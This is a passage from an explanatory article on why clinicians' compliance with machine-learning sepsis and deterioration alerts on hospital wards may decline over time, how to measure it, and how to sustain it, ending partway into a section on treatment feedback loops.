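# Clinicians' compliance with AI alerts over time in hospital wards, and how to sustain it

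## What is an AI alert on a hospital ward, and what counts as complying with it?

An AI alert is a notification that staff receive when a machine-learning model estimates that a patient's risk of getting seriously worse in the coming hours has crossed a set threshold. Many hospitals run software that estimates this risk from the electronic records of patients on general wards. Some programs estimate the risk of cardiac arrest, and others the risk of sepsis, the organ failure that follows when the body's response to an infection goes out of control. The result is a number called an early warning score. Older programs calculate it by adding up points for abnormal vital signs, while newer ones use a machine-learning model fitted to the records of thousands of past patients.

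An alert helps a patient only if someone acts on it. A nurse halfway through a shift may get an alert about a patient who looked well an hour ago. If it is her hundredth such alert, most of the earlier ones were false alarms, and other patients are waiting, she has to decide whether to go to the bedside. A hospital that buys such a system needs to know whether she will still go in a year or two, when the people who installed it have moved on to other projects.

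### From a vital sign to a treatment

DeepCARS, a Korean system made by the company VUNO, is a simple example of how an alert works. *Clinical Effectiveness of AI-Based Cardiac Arrest Prediction System for General Ward Patients* (Kim, Kim and colleagues, 2026) describes its use on the wards of four university hospitals in a randomised trial. A nurse measures a patient's heart rate, respiratory rate, blood pressure and temperature and enters them in the record. After each entry, the software uses the measurements since admission to recalculate a score from 0 to 100 for the patient's risk of cardiac arrest within 24 hours. If the score exceeds the hospital's threshold, the software sends an alert and then suppresses repeats for the rest of that calendar day. The rapid response team (critical-care staff who come to ward patients who are getting worse) reviews the patient. The protocol also recommends,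 but does not require, that ward staff reassess the patient's care.

An alert can go wrong before any clinician has to respond to it. *Machine learning on asynchronous clinical pages to predict clinical deterioration* points out that vital signs and laboratory results often reach the record late or inconsistently, so a score may reflect the patient's condition some hours earlier. Setting the alert threshold is also partly a decision about how much work the staff can take on. The four Korean hospitals each picked the value that would produce about as many alerts as their existing system did.

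Many systems include an acknowledgement step between the notification and the bedside, in which someone taps or clicks to confirm that they have seen the alert. *A pilot study to investigate real-time digital alerting from wearable sensors* describes a strict version on a surgical ward, where fixed limits on vital signs, rather than an AI model, triggered the alerts. The alert went to the patient's own nurse. If she had not acknowledged it after 15 minutes, the system sent a reminder, and after 30 minutes it alerted the senior nurse in charge. Acknowledgements are easy to count because each one leaves a time stamp, but they only show that somebody touched the device.

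The steps that can help the patient come afterwards. The nurse assesses him at the bedside. If she is worried, she calls a doctor or the rapid response team, who may give fluids, antibiotics or oxygen, or move him to intensive care.

### How the alert reaches someone

Systems differ a good deal in how they deliver the notification. *Strategies for Embedding Prediction Models in Clinical Decision‑Making Workflows* (Amusa, Okunola and colleagues, 2026) reviewed published deployments and found that the most common form was the interruptive pop-up, a window that the user must deal with before continuing. A pop-up reaches whoever has the patient's chart open, which is one reason to aim it at nurses. In *Impact of a deep learning sepsis prediction model on quality of care*, Boussina, Shashikumar and colleagues (2024) chose nurses to receive alerts from their sepsis model COMPOSER in two San Diego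 emergency departments because nurses open charts often, while an emergency physician with 15 to 20 patients might not open the right one in time.

A passive display shows a score or an icon on a screen that nurses and doctors already use, and they choose when to look at it. *Human–machine teaming is key to AI adoption* describes a community hospital that moved from a rule-based sepsis pop-up to a machine-learning system called TREWS. TREWS marks the patient with an icon in the clinician's patient list. A nurse can screen the alert and pass it on, and a physician or advanced practice provider then records whether the patient has sepsis.

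Other hospitals send the alert first to someone other than the bedside nurse. A worklist ranks the patients above a threshold for a team to work through. At Duke University Hospital, rapid response nurses watch such a list for sepsis in the emergency department. A team message goes to named people by pager or inbox. Amusa and colleagues describe one that nurses in a surgical intensive care unit used to call residents, pharmacists and the charge nurse to the bedside together. Some alerts also link to a ready-made set of orders, which mainly helps staff who are allowed to prescribe.

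How an alert is delivered affects what a hospital can later measure. A pop-up that blocks the screen will almost inevitably have a high acknowledgement rate. A passive display may record no acknowledgements, in which case the hospital has to infer the response from what happened to the patient. Published work is often vague about how alerts are delivered and handled. *Real-Time Artificial Intelligence for Early Sepsis Prediction Using Dynamic Clinical Data*, a 2026 systematic review, found that studies were inconsistent in how they addressed who receives the alert and what should trigger escalation.

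### What to count

Compliance is the share of alerts followed by the response that the hospital's protocol specifies. There are several steps between an alert and that response, and a hospital can get very different compliance rates from the same alerts depending on which step it counts.

In the SCREEN trial, Arabi and colleagues tested a sepsis alert on the wards of five Saudi hospitals between 2019 and 2021. The alert was rule-based and used no machine learning. It fired when a patient met two of three criteria (fast breathing, low blood pressure, altered mental state) within 12 hours. On some wards staff saw the alerts, while on others the software logged them without showing them to staff. The shares below come from Critical Care Reviews' summary of the trial and refer to patients who triggered at least one alert.

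| Step | Visible alerts | Silent alerts |
|---|---|---|
| Nurse acknowledged | 73.4% | 12.2% |
| Physician acknowledged | 72.3% | 12.7% |
| Lactate test within 12 hours | 14.2% | 10.3% |
| Intravenous fluids within 12 hours | 14.4% | 6.8% |
| Blood cultures during the ward stay | 60.3% | 49.9% |
| New antibiotics during the ward stay | 80.8% | 72.2% |

The response to this alert could correctly be reported as 73%, 14% or 81%, depending on what counts as a response. The right-hand column shows that doctors gave new antibiotics to 72% of patients whose alerts no one was meant to see, so most of the 81% would probably have received them anyway. (These percentages are unadjusted, and the two groups were on the wards at different stages of the pandemic.) A doctor who examines a patient and finds no sign of infection has little reason to order a lactate test, so the 14% figure doesn't show that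 staff neglected the other 86%.

The compliance rate also depends on how long clinicians are given to respond. *Factors driving provider adoption of the TREWS machine learning-based early warning system* (Henry, Adams and colleagues, 2022) followed TREWS in emergency departments and inpatient units at five hospitals. Clinicians entered an evaluation for 53% of alerted patients within one hour, for 73% within three hours and for 89% at some point. Because hours matter in sepsis, the three-hour figure is more useful to a hospital than the 89% that gets quoted.

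The compliance rate also depends on whether it is counted per interaction or per nurse. Tănase, Mureșan and colleagues (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence Legal Literacy and Procedure-Concordant Use*, audited ten alert interactions for each of 87 nurses on general wards, in intensive care and in the emergency department of a Romanian hospital. They checked five duties from the hospital's own procedure, including recording that a human had verified the output and noting the software version. Of the 870 interactions, 76.0% met the standard, but only 50.6% of the nurses met it every time. Both figures measure paperwork, so a nurse who responded quickly and saved the patient but didn't note the software version would still fail.

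When a response is optional, researchers have to decide what counts as one. An earlier ward trial of DeepCARS, *Clinical Effectiveness of an Artificial Intelligence-Based Prediction Model for Cardiac Arrest*, counted any reassessment or treatment within 24 hours, and 48.4% of the 2,906 alerted patients received one. That window is generous, because the model predicts cardiac arrest within the same 24 hours.

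An override is the dismissal of an alert without doing what it recommends, but the line between overriding and complying is blurred. In the San Diego emergency departments, nurses left only 5.9% of COMPOSER alerts unacknowledged, and *Integrating artificial intelligence into healthcare systems*, a published comment on the study, treats that 5.9% as the share dismissed. Yet nurses said they would notify a doctor immediately for only about 55% of alerts. For the remaining two-fifths or so, they gave other answers, including that treatment was already under way or that they suspected no infection. An answer of "no infection suspected" counts as compliance in the log, even though the nurse has overruled the model's prediction.

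She may well have been right, so compliance needs to be considered alongside appropriate response, which means acting on an alert that deserves action and setting aside one that does not, as clinical reviewers judge it afterwards. *Barriers and facilitators to effective electronic health record-based sepsis screening* describes a children's intensive care unit where each automated alert prompted the nurse to complete a short second screen, and a positive result led to a team huddle at the bedside. In one cohort, 895 alerts led to 503 completed screens, of which 40 were positive. Fewer than 5% of alerts therefore led to a positive screen, but the 463 negative screens were also fully compliant, because the nurse followed the protocol and concluded that the child probably did not have sepsis. The shortfall in compliance was the 392 alerts without a completed screen, and the counts don't show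 how many of those children needed one.

### Why most alerts are false

Sensitivity is the share of patients with the condition whom the model flags. Positive predictive value, or PPV, is the share of alerts that are correct. Models on general wards usually have high sensitivity but low PPV.

Yu, Gupta and colleagues (2022), in *Sepsis Prediction for the General Ward Setting*, built a sepsis model at a large hospital in St. Louis and ran it hourly on records from 17,441 past stays. No clinician saw the alerts, and the researchers counted each stay once, at its first alert.

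| | Sepsis | No sepsis | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alert | 388 | 3,144 | 3,532 |
| No alert | 169 | 13,740 | 13,909 |
| Total | 557 | 16,884 | 17,441 |

Sensitivity is 388 divided by 557, or 69.7%. PPV is 388 divided by 3,532, or 11.0%. About eight of every nine alerts were false.

PPV is low mostly because sepsis is rare in this group. For each patient with sepsis there were about 30 without. The model flagged 70% of patients with sepsis and 19% of those without, so for each patient with sepsis it produced on average 0.7 true alerts and 5.6 false ones, or eight false alerts for every true one. If sepsis were twice as common and the model flagged the same share of each group, PPV would rise to about 20%. For the same reason, PPV measured in an emergency department, where more patients arrive with infections, is a poor guide to PPV on a ward.

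The model is still useful. Flagged patients had an 11.0% chance of sepsis, compared with 1.2% for unflagged patients, and a team that checked only the flagged fifth of patients would have seen seven in ten of those with sepsis. That is about nine checks per case, which is reasonable if a check means looking at the patient but does not justify giving antibiotics to everyone flagged. The share of alerts judged correct also depends on which outcomes are counted. Yu and colleagues found that 29.1% of flagged patients had some sepsis-related event within 48 hours, but the largest share of those events was doctors taking cultures, which indicates suspicion more than disease.

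Raising the threshold makes alerts more trustworthy but misses more patients. In *A High-Precision Time-Varying Survival Model for Early Prediction of Patient Deterioration*, Joshi, Wood and colleagues (2026) compared their own model with NEWS2, the points-based score that English hospitals use, on wards in Wigan, England. Their model had a PPV of 60% and a sensitivity of 14% at its strictest setting, while NEWS2 had a PPV of 16% and a sensitivity of 38% at its emergency threshold. The model's 60% PPV came from a three-month test with 86 deteriorations, and it fell to 39% when the team extended the evaluation to September 2025.

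Alert burden is the number of alerts a nurse receives in a given time, and it varies widely between systems. COMPOSER sent each emergency nurse 1.65 alerts a month on average, so a nurse would take about five years to receive 100. Amusa and colleagues describe an older early-warning alert at two Duke hospitals that fired more than 100 times in 24 hours for some individual patients; nurses ignored 86% of its 175,357 alerts. With a PPV like the one in St. Louis, about 11 of a nurse's first 100 alerts would be true, and the chance that any given ten in a row are all false is about 31%. Many researchers suspect that such runs of false alerts contribute to alert fatigue, a lasting fall in appropriate responses.

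### The implementation period

Almost every figure above was collected while somebody was looking after the system. The implementation period is the months after a system goes live, when a project team trains staff, monitors use and solves problems. It usually follows some months of preparation.

*Statistical analysis plan for the Steppedwedge Cluster Randomized trial* defines the SCREEN intervention as the alert together with training, audit and feedback (measuring what staff do and reporting the results to them). It also lists a sepsis awareness campaign across all five hospitals, training sessions before each ward went live, regular webinars with the leaders of active wards, and an intranet page of teaching material. The trial therefore did not test the pop-up alert on its own.

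The AI systems had similar support. Preparation for COMPOSER began about six months before launch, and nurses, doctors and others agreed on the list of possible answers to the alert. For TREWS, educators met the clinicians at each hospital and recruited local champions. Engineers ran the software without showing its alerts to clinicians while they monitored the number of alerts, and a small group of users tried it before everyone else. Weekly emails on how each unit was handling its alerts continued into what the team called the maintenance stage, so the 89% of alerts that clinicians evaluated came from hospitals where responses were still being monitored.

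Sustainment is the continued use of a practice, with continued benefit, after this support has ended. Data on it are harder to find. Boussina and colleagues found that responses to COMPOSER held steady over five months, but acknowledged that a sudden new intervention may raise awareness temporarily and that it was uncertain whether its effect would last. The new Korean trial will not resolve this uncertainty either. Its four hospitals introduced DeepCARS one after another within a single year, so the first will have at most 9.6 months of use and the last 2.4, and staff education continued throughout. The investigators do plan to examine whether response times changed over those months.

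## Why might clinicians respond less as time passes?

Suppose the Korean investigators find that staff took longer to answer DeepCARS alerts in the ninth month than in the first. Perhaps the nurses had stopped noticing the alerts, were too busy, or had learned that most alerts were false. Enthusiasm from the launch may have faded, trained staff may have left, or junior nurses may have grown tired of doctors snapping at them. The hospital would want to know which of these happened before spending money on a remedy, since training is unlikely to help much if nurses have correctly noticed that an alert is usually wrong. The explanations differ in when response should fall, which staff should respond less, and what should restore it, so a hospital's own data can in principle distinguish them.

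### Habituation

Habituation is a weakening response to a repeated stimulus. It is one of the simplest kinds of learning and doesn't need a brain. Gershman (2024), in *Habituation as optimal filtering*, describes the sensitive plant *Mimosa*, which folds its leaflets when touched but reopens them if the touching continues, as it does in rain.

An animal may respond less because it has habituated or because it is tired, so researchers look for other features to tell the two apart. Rankin, Abrams and colleagues (2009) updated the list of these features in *Habituation revisited*, and three matter most for alerts: the response recovers at least partly if the stimulus stops for a while, returns when the stimulus changes, and weakens faster when the stimulus comes more often. *Habituation of reinforcer effectiveness* treats the effect of a change as the decisive test. In its example, rats gradually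 lost interest in switching on a light at the front of their box, but responded more again when the same action switched on a light at the back, which they would not have done if they were simply tired.

The evidence closest to hospital pop-ups comes from studies of computer security warnings. In *How Polymorphic Warnings Reduce Habituation in the Brain*, Anderson, Kirwan and colleagues used brain scans and found that activity in visual areas dropped sharply by the second time a person saw a warning. In a longer study, *Tuning Out Security Warnings*, Vance, Jenkins and colleagues (2018) scanned the brains of 15 young adults on five consecutive days while an eye tracker recorded where they looked. Each person saw 40 warnings four times a day. Half the warnings always looked the same, and the others changed colour, gained a symbol or moved. People's eyes came to rest on a warning an average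 of 9.1 times on the first day and 7.4 times on the fifth. A night's break restored only some of the lost attention, and by the fifth day the scans showed no significant overnight recovery.

The same team then tested whether behaviour also changed. They built an app store and asked 102 students to install and rank three apps each weekday for three weeks. Before each installation, a warning listed the app's permissions. The team had told the students to refuse any app with one of four dangerous permissions, such as deleting their photos. Students who always saw the same warning design refused 87% of dangerous apps at the start and 55% at the end. Among students whose warnings kept changing in appearance, the rate fell from 87% to 76%.

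Habituation probably doesn't explain all of the first group's fall in compliance. Students who installed a forbidden app and came to no harm also learned that ignoring a warning could be harmless, and three weeks of ranking obscure apps must have been dull. Because both groups had these experiences, the 21-point gap between them at the end is the best estimate of how much the unchanging design reduced compliance. The 11-point fall in the other group could have several causes.

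A nurse may also be habituated to an alert she has never seen. Vance, Eargle and colleagues (2019), in *The Fog of Warnings*, gave 600 people online a picture-sorting task and showed each of them one security warning. Half saw it after the first picture and the rest after the fifteenth, by which time they had clicked through 14 routine notifications. The notifications made people pay less attention to the warning and heed it less often, and the effect was stronger the more the warning looked like the notifications. The researchers also tested for fatigue and concluded that it did not explain the effect. On a ward where the record system produces dozens of similar windows a day, an AI alert in the same style might get a poor response from the start.

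If habituation is the cause, response should fall steeply over the first alerts and then level off. It should recover a little after days off and more strongly after a redesign. Staff couldn't explain the decline in an interview because, as Vance and colleagues point out, habituation doesn't require awareness. Habituation is a poor explanation for a decline that begins in the ninth month, or for one among staff who seldom see the alert. The emergency nurses in San Diego, for example, received fewer than two COMPOSER alerts a month, which left weeks for their attention to recover.

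### Overload

Clinicians with too much to do will leave some tasks undone, which can include responding to alerts, even when the alerts still seem new to them. *Effects of workload, work complexity, and repeated alerts on alert fatigue* (Ancker, Edwards and colleagues, 2017) defines overload as having a large amount of information and too little time or mental capacity to pick out what matters. Uninformative alerts add to the overload because even dismissing one takes a moment of attention.

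Overload depends on clinicians' current workload, so months of exposure to alerts shouldn't matter. Suppose a nurse has time for four unscheduled bedside checks in a shift. She can respond to every alert if she gets four, but only half of them if the hospital installs two more prediction models and she gets eight. Her compliance would fall from 100% to 50% without any change in her attitude to the alerts, and it would return to 100% on the first shift after the hospital switched the extra models off.

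Ancker and colleagues cite a randomised trial of public health messages to clinicians in which each additional message per week cut the odds of remembering a message's content by 41%. Evidence from hospital wards is less exact. Healio's *Nurse response time to alarms varies based on intuition* (2017) reports research in children's hospitals that connected responses to bedside monitor alarms with the time nurses had spent working, the number of patients per nurse, and physical and mental fatigue. Such conditions change from one shift to the next, so compliance should vary with them and be worst on short-staffed shifts. A lasting decline would need a lasting rise in workload, or in the number of alerts from all systems together. That second condition is easy to miss when each project team counts only its own alerts. (Ancker and colleagues tested overload against loss of response over time in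 outpatient clinics, and their results favoured overload.)

### Learning from false alarms

A nurse can also respond less because she has learned how often the alert is right. Whether she should go depends on her estimate of the chance that the alert is true (*p*), the benefit of reaching a patient who really is deteriorating (*B*), and the loss from going (*C*), which includes her time and whatever her other patients lose. She should go when *p* × *B* is greater than *C*, or equivalently when *p* is greater than *C*/*B*. If *B* is 100 units and *C* is 15, she should go whenever she believes the alert has more than a 15% chance of being true.

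Now suppose she starts by putting the chance that an alert is true at 50%. She holds this belief about as firmly as if she had already seen ten alerts, five of them true. Statisticians write this belief as Beta(5,5). Each new alert adds one to the ten, and each new true alert also adds one to the five, so if *k* of the first *n* alerts were true, her estimate is (5 + *k*)/(10 + *n*). Suppose also that the model's PPV is 11%, as it was in the St. Louis study.

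| Alerts seen | True alerts | Her estimate for the next alert | Does she go? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 5/10 = 50% | Yes |
| 10 | 1 | 6/20 = 30% | Yes |
| 50 | 5 | 10/60 = 16.7% | Yes |
| 100 | 11 | 16/110 = 14.5% | No |

A nurse may stop responding to alerts somewhere between the fiftieth and the hundredth because she overestimated at first how often they were right, and her estimate has since become more accurate. This can happen even when the model is as accurate as on the day it went live and she is neither tired nor inattentive.

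With average luck, her estimate falls below 15% at about the 88th alert. Some nurses would stop much sooner. A nurse has about a 6% chance that her first 24 alerts are all false, which would already put her estimate at 14.7%. Because nurses would stop at different times, the ward's average response rate would fall gradually even if each nurse stopped abruptly. Time matters only because alerts accumulate. At ten alerts a week, the 88th arrives in about nine weeks, while at the San Diego rate it takes more than four years.

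The starting belief also matters, and few nurses are likely to start at 50%. Bonafide and colleagues (2015) found that only 1.0% of 1,431 monitor alarms on a children's hospital ward needed any action. A nurse used to alarms like those might give a new alert a 20% chance of needing action. If she gives that belief the same weight of ten cases, she stops responding after about 13 alerts.

Laboratory work broadly supports the idea that people learn this way. *Effects of Trust, Self-Confidence, and Feedback on the Use of Decision Automation* describes a "cry wolf" effect, in which frequent false alarms lower people's trust in a system, so they respond more slowly and less often. But people don't usually stop all at once. In *Human Probability Matching Behaviour In Response To Alarms Of Varying Reliability*, Bliss, Gilson and Deaton (1995) found that about 90% of their subjects responded to roughly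 the share of alarms they expected to be true, and only about 10% responded to all or none. For most nurses, then, the third column of the table may predict behaviour better than the fourth. Their response rate would fall from 50% to 30% over the first ten alerts and change little between the fiftieth and the hundredth, a pattern that could be mistaken for habituation.

Experiments on driving have given less clear results. In *Can unreliable auditory hazard warnings help the driver?*, participants ignored the warnings whether or not they were highly reliable, and the article cites simulator studies in which compliance was similar at different false alarm rates. Drivers can see the road for themselves, just as a nurse can see her patient. The simple model leaves out this direct observation and treats all alerts as alike, but a nurse who knows her patients may keep responding to the alerts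 that fit what she has seen and stop responding to the others.

Habituation and learning from false alarms may not be entirely separate either. Gershman models habituation as the updating of a belief. In his model, an organism estimates how strong a signal really is, and its response equals the probability that the true strength exceeds a danger threshold. Harmless repetitions make it more certain that the strength is below the threshold, so the response shrinks. The main difference from the nurse in the table, who gives old alerts full weight indefinitely, is that Gershman's organism lives in a changing world, where old evidence loses its value, so its response recovers after a rest.

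Some practical tests could help distinguish habituation from a learned estimate of how often the alert is right. If nurses have habituated, their response should partly recover after a two-week holiday or a change in the alert's colours. Neither should change the mind of a nurse who has learned that the alert is usually wrong. News that the model has become more accurate should raise her estimate but do little for habituation. Somebody would have to tell her, because a nurse who no longer goes to the bedside has fewer chances to find out for herself.

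The nurse in the example would keep responding as long as the PPV stayed above her threshold, even if it was fairly low. At a PPV of 22%, her estimate after 100 alerts would be about 25%, so she would keep responding. The hospital could also lower her threshold by making the response take less effort. If a quick look at the chart were enough as a first step and took 10 units of effort instead of 15, she would continue even at a PPV of 11%, though only just.

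### Novelty and observation

In the first months after a launch, compliance may be above the level staff would otherwise settle at, because they are talking about the new system and trying it out. They also know that a project team is watching, and people often behave better when they know they are being observed, which researchers call the Hawthorne effect.

Interviews in Queensland public hospitals suggest how being observed may affect compliance. In *Developing a sociocultural framework of compliance*, Flenady, Dwyer and colleagues (2020) interviewed 20 nurses and 10 doctors about a rule-based early warning score that did not use AI. One nurse recalled that senior staff had taken a new graduate aside for failing to document what she did after escalating a patient's care. The graduate told her colleagues, and they became more careful too. A doctor described a campaign that told nurses they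 must call the emergency team and told doctors not to criticise them for it. Calls rose from two or three a day to ten, and the doctor thought some were ridiculous. If calls later fell from a peak like that, some of the decrease would be welcome.

The effects of novelty and observation should fade on different schedules. Novelty starts to wear off the day a hospital goes live, so in a trial like the Korean one, where hospitals start at different times, the timing of the decline should depend on each hospital's start date. The effect of observation should last as long as staff are observed, which for TREWS means as long as they kept getting weekly emails about how their unit was handling its alerts. When the emails stop, response should drop within weeks among heavy and light users alike, including nurses who have seen too few alerts to habituate to them or judge their accuracy.

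### Staff turnover

Staff turnover can lower a ward's compliance even if no individual's behaviour changes. In an invented example, trained nurses respond to 80% of alerts and untrained nurses to 50%, a fifth of the trained nurses leave each year, and nobody trains their replacements. Compliance would drop from 80% to 74% after one year, 69% after two and 65% after three. Because the fall depends on how quickly people leave, it is slow and would barely show in a five-month study.

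Losing one person can matter more than would be expected from the average if that person was the local champion or the manager who asked about missed alerts. A nurse in the Queensland study said her emergency department had not had stable management for years. Another participant said staff understood the purpose of the early warning system only after the training.

Turnover could also raise compliance, because new nurses have not yet habituated to the alert. In Queensland, participants said junior nurses followed the score to the letter, while some colleagues with 20 or 30 years' experience were openly hostile to the form. Comparing newcomers with long-serving staff in the same month could therefore help explain a decline. If newcomers respond less, missing training is a likely cause, but if they respond more, the long-serving staff have probably habituated or lost faith in the alert.

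### Ward culture and hierarchy

On a ward, responding to an alert often means a nurse has to phone a doctor, perhaps at night, and ask them to come. One nurse told Flenady and colleagues that doctors commonly reacted with "why are you doing that, stop calling me". Another said nurses had to "cherry-pick" which doctor to call. Some doctors did come at once, and some nurses found the score gave them the confidence to insist.

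Doctors can also make it hard for nurses to comply. The Queensland protocol lets a doctor change a patient's alarm limits, for example when a chronic lung disease makes abnormal readings normal for that patient. Nurses complained that doctors often announced such changes aloud but didn't enter them on the chart. When the patient reached the same score at the next observations, the nurse had to either call the emergency team again for someone doctors had just seen or break the protocol. Auditors then counted the incomplete chart against the nurse but didn't audit the doctor.

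Bypassing the protocol can also be a considered decision. Flenady and colleagues cite an earlier Australian study by Shearer and colleagues, who interviewed 83 clinicians involved in failures to call the rapid response team. The most common reason for not calling was that bedside staff believed they had the situation under control. Flenady and colleagues also cite Kitto and colleagues, who pointed out that nurses and doctors have separate decision-making routes and communicate poorly with each other.

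In the earlier inequality, a hostile reception raises the burden of acting. If the prospect of an irritated doctor raises it from 15 units to 25, the nurse acts only if she thinks the alert has at least a 25% chance of being true. Her estimate drops below that after about 18 alerts instead of 88. Two wards with the same model and the same PPV could therefore have very different compliance.

Interviews like these can explain why compliance is low, but they are weaker evidence about why it might fall over time. The Queensland researchers interviewed each person only once and recruited participants partly by word of mouth. The interviewees mainly attributed complacency to other people. Culture alone should produce lasting differences between wards but no general trend. It could cause a decline if a supportive consultant left, or if new nurses copied colleagues who had already given up on the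 alert.

### Expected patterns and remedies

More than one of these mechanisms may operate on the same ward, and some remedies for one would do nothing for another.

| Mechanism | Expected pattern over time | Remedy implied |
|---|---|---|
| Habituation | Steep fall over the first alerts, then level; partial recovery after days off | Change the alert's appearance, keep it distinct from routine pop-ups, send fewer |
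| Overload | Varies with each shift's workload; lasting fall only if workload or total alerts rise | Remove uninformative alerts from all systems, add staff |
| Learning from false alarms | Falls with the number of alerts each person has seen, faster at low PPV; a holiday doesn't restore it | Raise PPV, make the first check quicker, tell staff how alerts turned out |
| Novelty | Fades from each hospital's own launch date | Judge the system on later months |
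| Observation | Drops soon after monitoring stops | Continue audit and feedback |
| Staff turnover | Slow fall over years; newcomers respond least | Train every new starter, replace champions who leave |
| Culture and hierarchy | Lasting differences between wards; shifts when leaders or norms change | Support nurses who call, audit doctors' part of the protocol too |

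## How can a real decline be told from something that only looks like one?

Before a hospital looks for the cause of a decline, it has to establish that staff really are responding less. Researchers have no agreed way of doing this. For *Alert fatigue measurement in clinical decision support* (2026), Ray, Wilson and colleagues searched 22 earlier systematic reviews of alerts to doctors for a definition of alert fatigue that could be applied to data. Only one review stated how it recognised fatigue, and it used the number of alerts as a stand-in. That number doesn't measure how clinicians respond to the alerts.

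Ray and colleagues propose that alert fatigue is present when the rate of appropriate responses falls significantly below an established baseline and stays there, after researchers have allowed for other things that affect how staff respond. They call this definition hypothetical and say it needs testing. It does not specify how long the baseline period should be or how long the fall must last. If the baseline is the first few months, it includes the enthusiasm of the launch, and an ordinary return to normal will count as fatigue. The definition could also miss fatigue in a nurse already worn down by other pop-ups, who may respond poorly from the first day and so show no decline.

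### What the usual measures miss

Ten of the 22 reviews reported an override rate and ten an acceptance rate, but only three reported whether the overrides were appropriate. Without that, a high override rate is hard to interpret. Ray and colleagues give the example of a study of outpatient prescribing in which doctors' overrides of drug-interaction alerts were the most often inappropriate, although doctors overrode other kinds of alert more often. Their argument is that worn-out doctors would dismiss every kind of alert at about the same rate, so these doctors had probably misjudged the interaction alerts in particular. Clearer wording might then help more than fewer alerts. (The inference isn't watertight, since a tired doctor may still spare some attention for alerts that look serious.)

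Override rates also depend on how often the software repeats an alert. *Habit and Automaticity in Medical Alert Override* (Wang, Goh and colleagues, 2022) studied a pop-up at a Singapore hospital campus that asked doctors whether an inpatient still needed a urinary catheter. Doctors dismissed 91.2% of 66,049 alerts. But a dismissed alert came back each time a doctor opened the patient's record, and the 1,874 patients had more than 30 alerts each on average. Doctors answered 5,813 alerts, about three per patient, so counting by patient instead of by alert might show that they dealt with most of the catheters.

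The same repetition makes the study's main finding harder to interpret. The researchers gave each doctor a habit score that moved a fixed fraction of the way towards 1 after every dismissal and towards 0 after every answer. With a fraction of one tenth, ten dismissals in a row raise the score from 0 to about 0.65. Doctors were more likely to dismiss the next alert when their score was high. Habit could explain this, but a doctor's reason for dismissing the first reminder about a patient also usually still holds for the second. The researchers adjusted for the number of alerts each doctor had received about each patient, but this may not remove the problem entirely.

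Another common measure is how long an alert stays open. *Evaluating the Impact of Interruptive Alerts within a Health System* (Elias, Peterson and colleagues, 2019) timed more than 1.2 million pop-ups at Duke's hospitals and clinics and found that clinicians closed 67% of the inpatient ones in under three seconds. When Duke introduced a new alert about uncontrolled blood pressure in outpatient clinics, the median time fell from 10 seconds in the first two months to 6 seconds in the third, and stayed there. In Singapore, the average time fell from 5.90 seconds at a doctor's first catheter alert to 2.43 seconds at the sixtieth.

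These look like habituation curves and may be, but people also read a familiar message faster, and Elias and colleagues could not link open time to any change in care. The Singapore averages also come partly from different doctors, because doctors received about 57 alerts each on average and many never reached a sixtieth. Open time also depends on the response an alert requires. Duke's inpatient clinicians needed a median of 2.2 seconds to accept an alert with a click and 7.1 seconds when they had to type a reply or pick one from a menu, so a redesign could triple open time without making clinicians more attentive.

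Some studies measure what happens after an alert rather than whether the clinician clicked on it. *Use of Electronic Health Record Access and Audit Logs* followed 616 alerts to primary care doctors and found that the doctor went straight on to the patient's record after 33.8% of them. The other alerts stayed on the screen for 26 seconds on average, so a doctor can leave an alert open for quite a long time and still not go straight on to the record. *Event Analysis for Automated Estimation of Absent and Persistent Medication Alerts* (2024) checks whether the problem behind a medication alert goes away, which it did for 56% of 11,428 alerts for hospital inpatients. A ward could similarly check for new vital signs or new orders in the hour after an AI alert, but much of this would happen without the alert, as the silent alerts in the SCREEN trial showed.

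### When the alerts change and the staff do not

Suppose staff act on 80% of true alerts and 40% of false ones, and keep doing so all year. The hospital gets 200 alerts a month. In January 30% of them are true, and by July only 10% are.

| | January (PPV 30%) | July (PPV 10%) |
|---|---|---|
| True alerts | 60, staff act on 48 | 20, staff act on 16 |
| False alerts | 140, staff act on 56 | 180, staff act on 72 |
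| Compliance | 104 of 200 = 52% | 88 of 200 = 44% |
| Appropriate responses | 48 + 84 = 132, or 66% | 16 + 108 = 124, or 62% |

Compliance has dropped by eight points although nobody has changed their behaviour. With these two response rates, compliance is 40% plus four tenths of the PPV, so every ten-point fall in PPV lowers compliance by four points.

The bottom row adds the true alerts that staff acted on to the false ones they set aside. It falls as well, because these staff are better at recognising true alerts than false ones and there are now fewer true ones. This is a problem for the definition that Ray and colleagues propose. Judging each response by clinical review is therefore not enough. The hospital has to report responses to true and false alerts separately, and in this example both would be flat.

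A rise in PPV can also hide a real decline. If the hospital raised the threshold in August and PPV went back up to 30%, the response rate could fall from 80% to 60% for true alerts and from 40% to 37% for false ones, and overall compliance would still be 44%.

PPV can shift because the hospital changes the threshold or because infections are more common in some seasons. *P-WIN deployment* (2026), a study that ran a deterioration model silently for 90 days in a children's intensive care unit, notes that a longer run might reveal seasonal effects. Comparing each month with the same month of the previous year accounts for most of these effects, but requires two years of data.

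The model can also become less accurate because patients, care or data have changed since developers built it, which is known as model drift. Patients and accuracy don't always change together. *Detecting changes in the performance of a clinical machine learning tool* describes a model that predicted blood culture results in an emergency department. Over 3,035 visits, the model's accuracy stayed within its expected range, but the share of patients admitted to the hospital did not. A hospital therefore needs to track both. As Amusa and colleagues point out, regulators encourage this monitoring without specifying a method, and the most direct method needs reliable data on which patients really had the condition, which many hospitals lack.

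Sometimes an alert is broken, and staff are right to ignore it. *A Systematic Approach to Screen, Identify, and Correct Malfunctioning Interruptive Alerts* (2025) describes how a Mayo Clinic team reviewed overridden inpatient pop-ups to find and correct the malfunctioning ones.

The average response rate can fall because the staff or wards being measured have changed, even if no one is responding less often. New staff without training can lower a ward's rate, as in the turnover example, and a new ward can lower the hospital's. If one ward responds to 70% of its alerts, and a second ward that gets as many alerts but responds to 40% joins the system in June, the hospital's rate drops to 55% within a month. Following the same wards and the same people over time removes this effect, but it excludes everyone who leaves.

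### Alerts that look false because treatment worked

Separating true alerts from false ones is harder than it looks in the table, because effective treatment can make a true alert look false. *Feedback loops in intensive care unit prognostic models* (Balcarcel, Mehta and colleagues, 2025) describes a model that predicts dangerously low blood pressure within six hours in ward patients with sepsis. Clinicians see the alert and give fluids and hydrocortisone, the patient's blood pressure holds, and the log records a prediction that did not come true.

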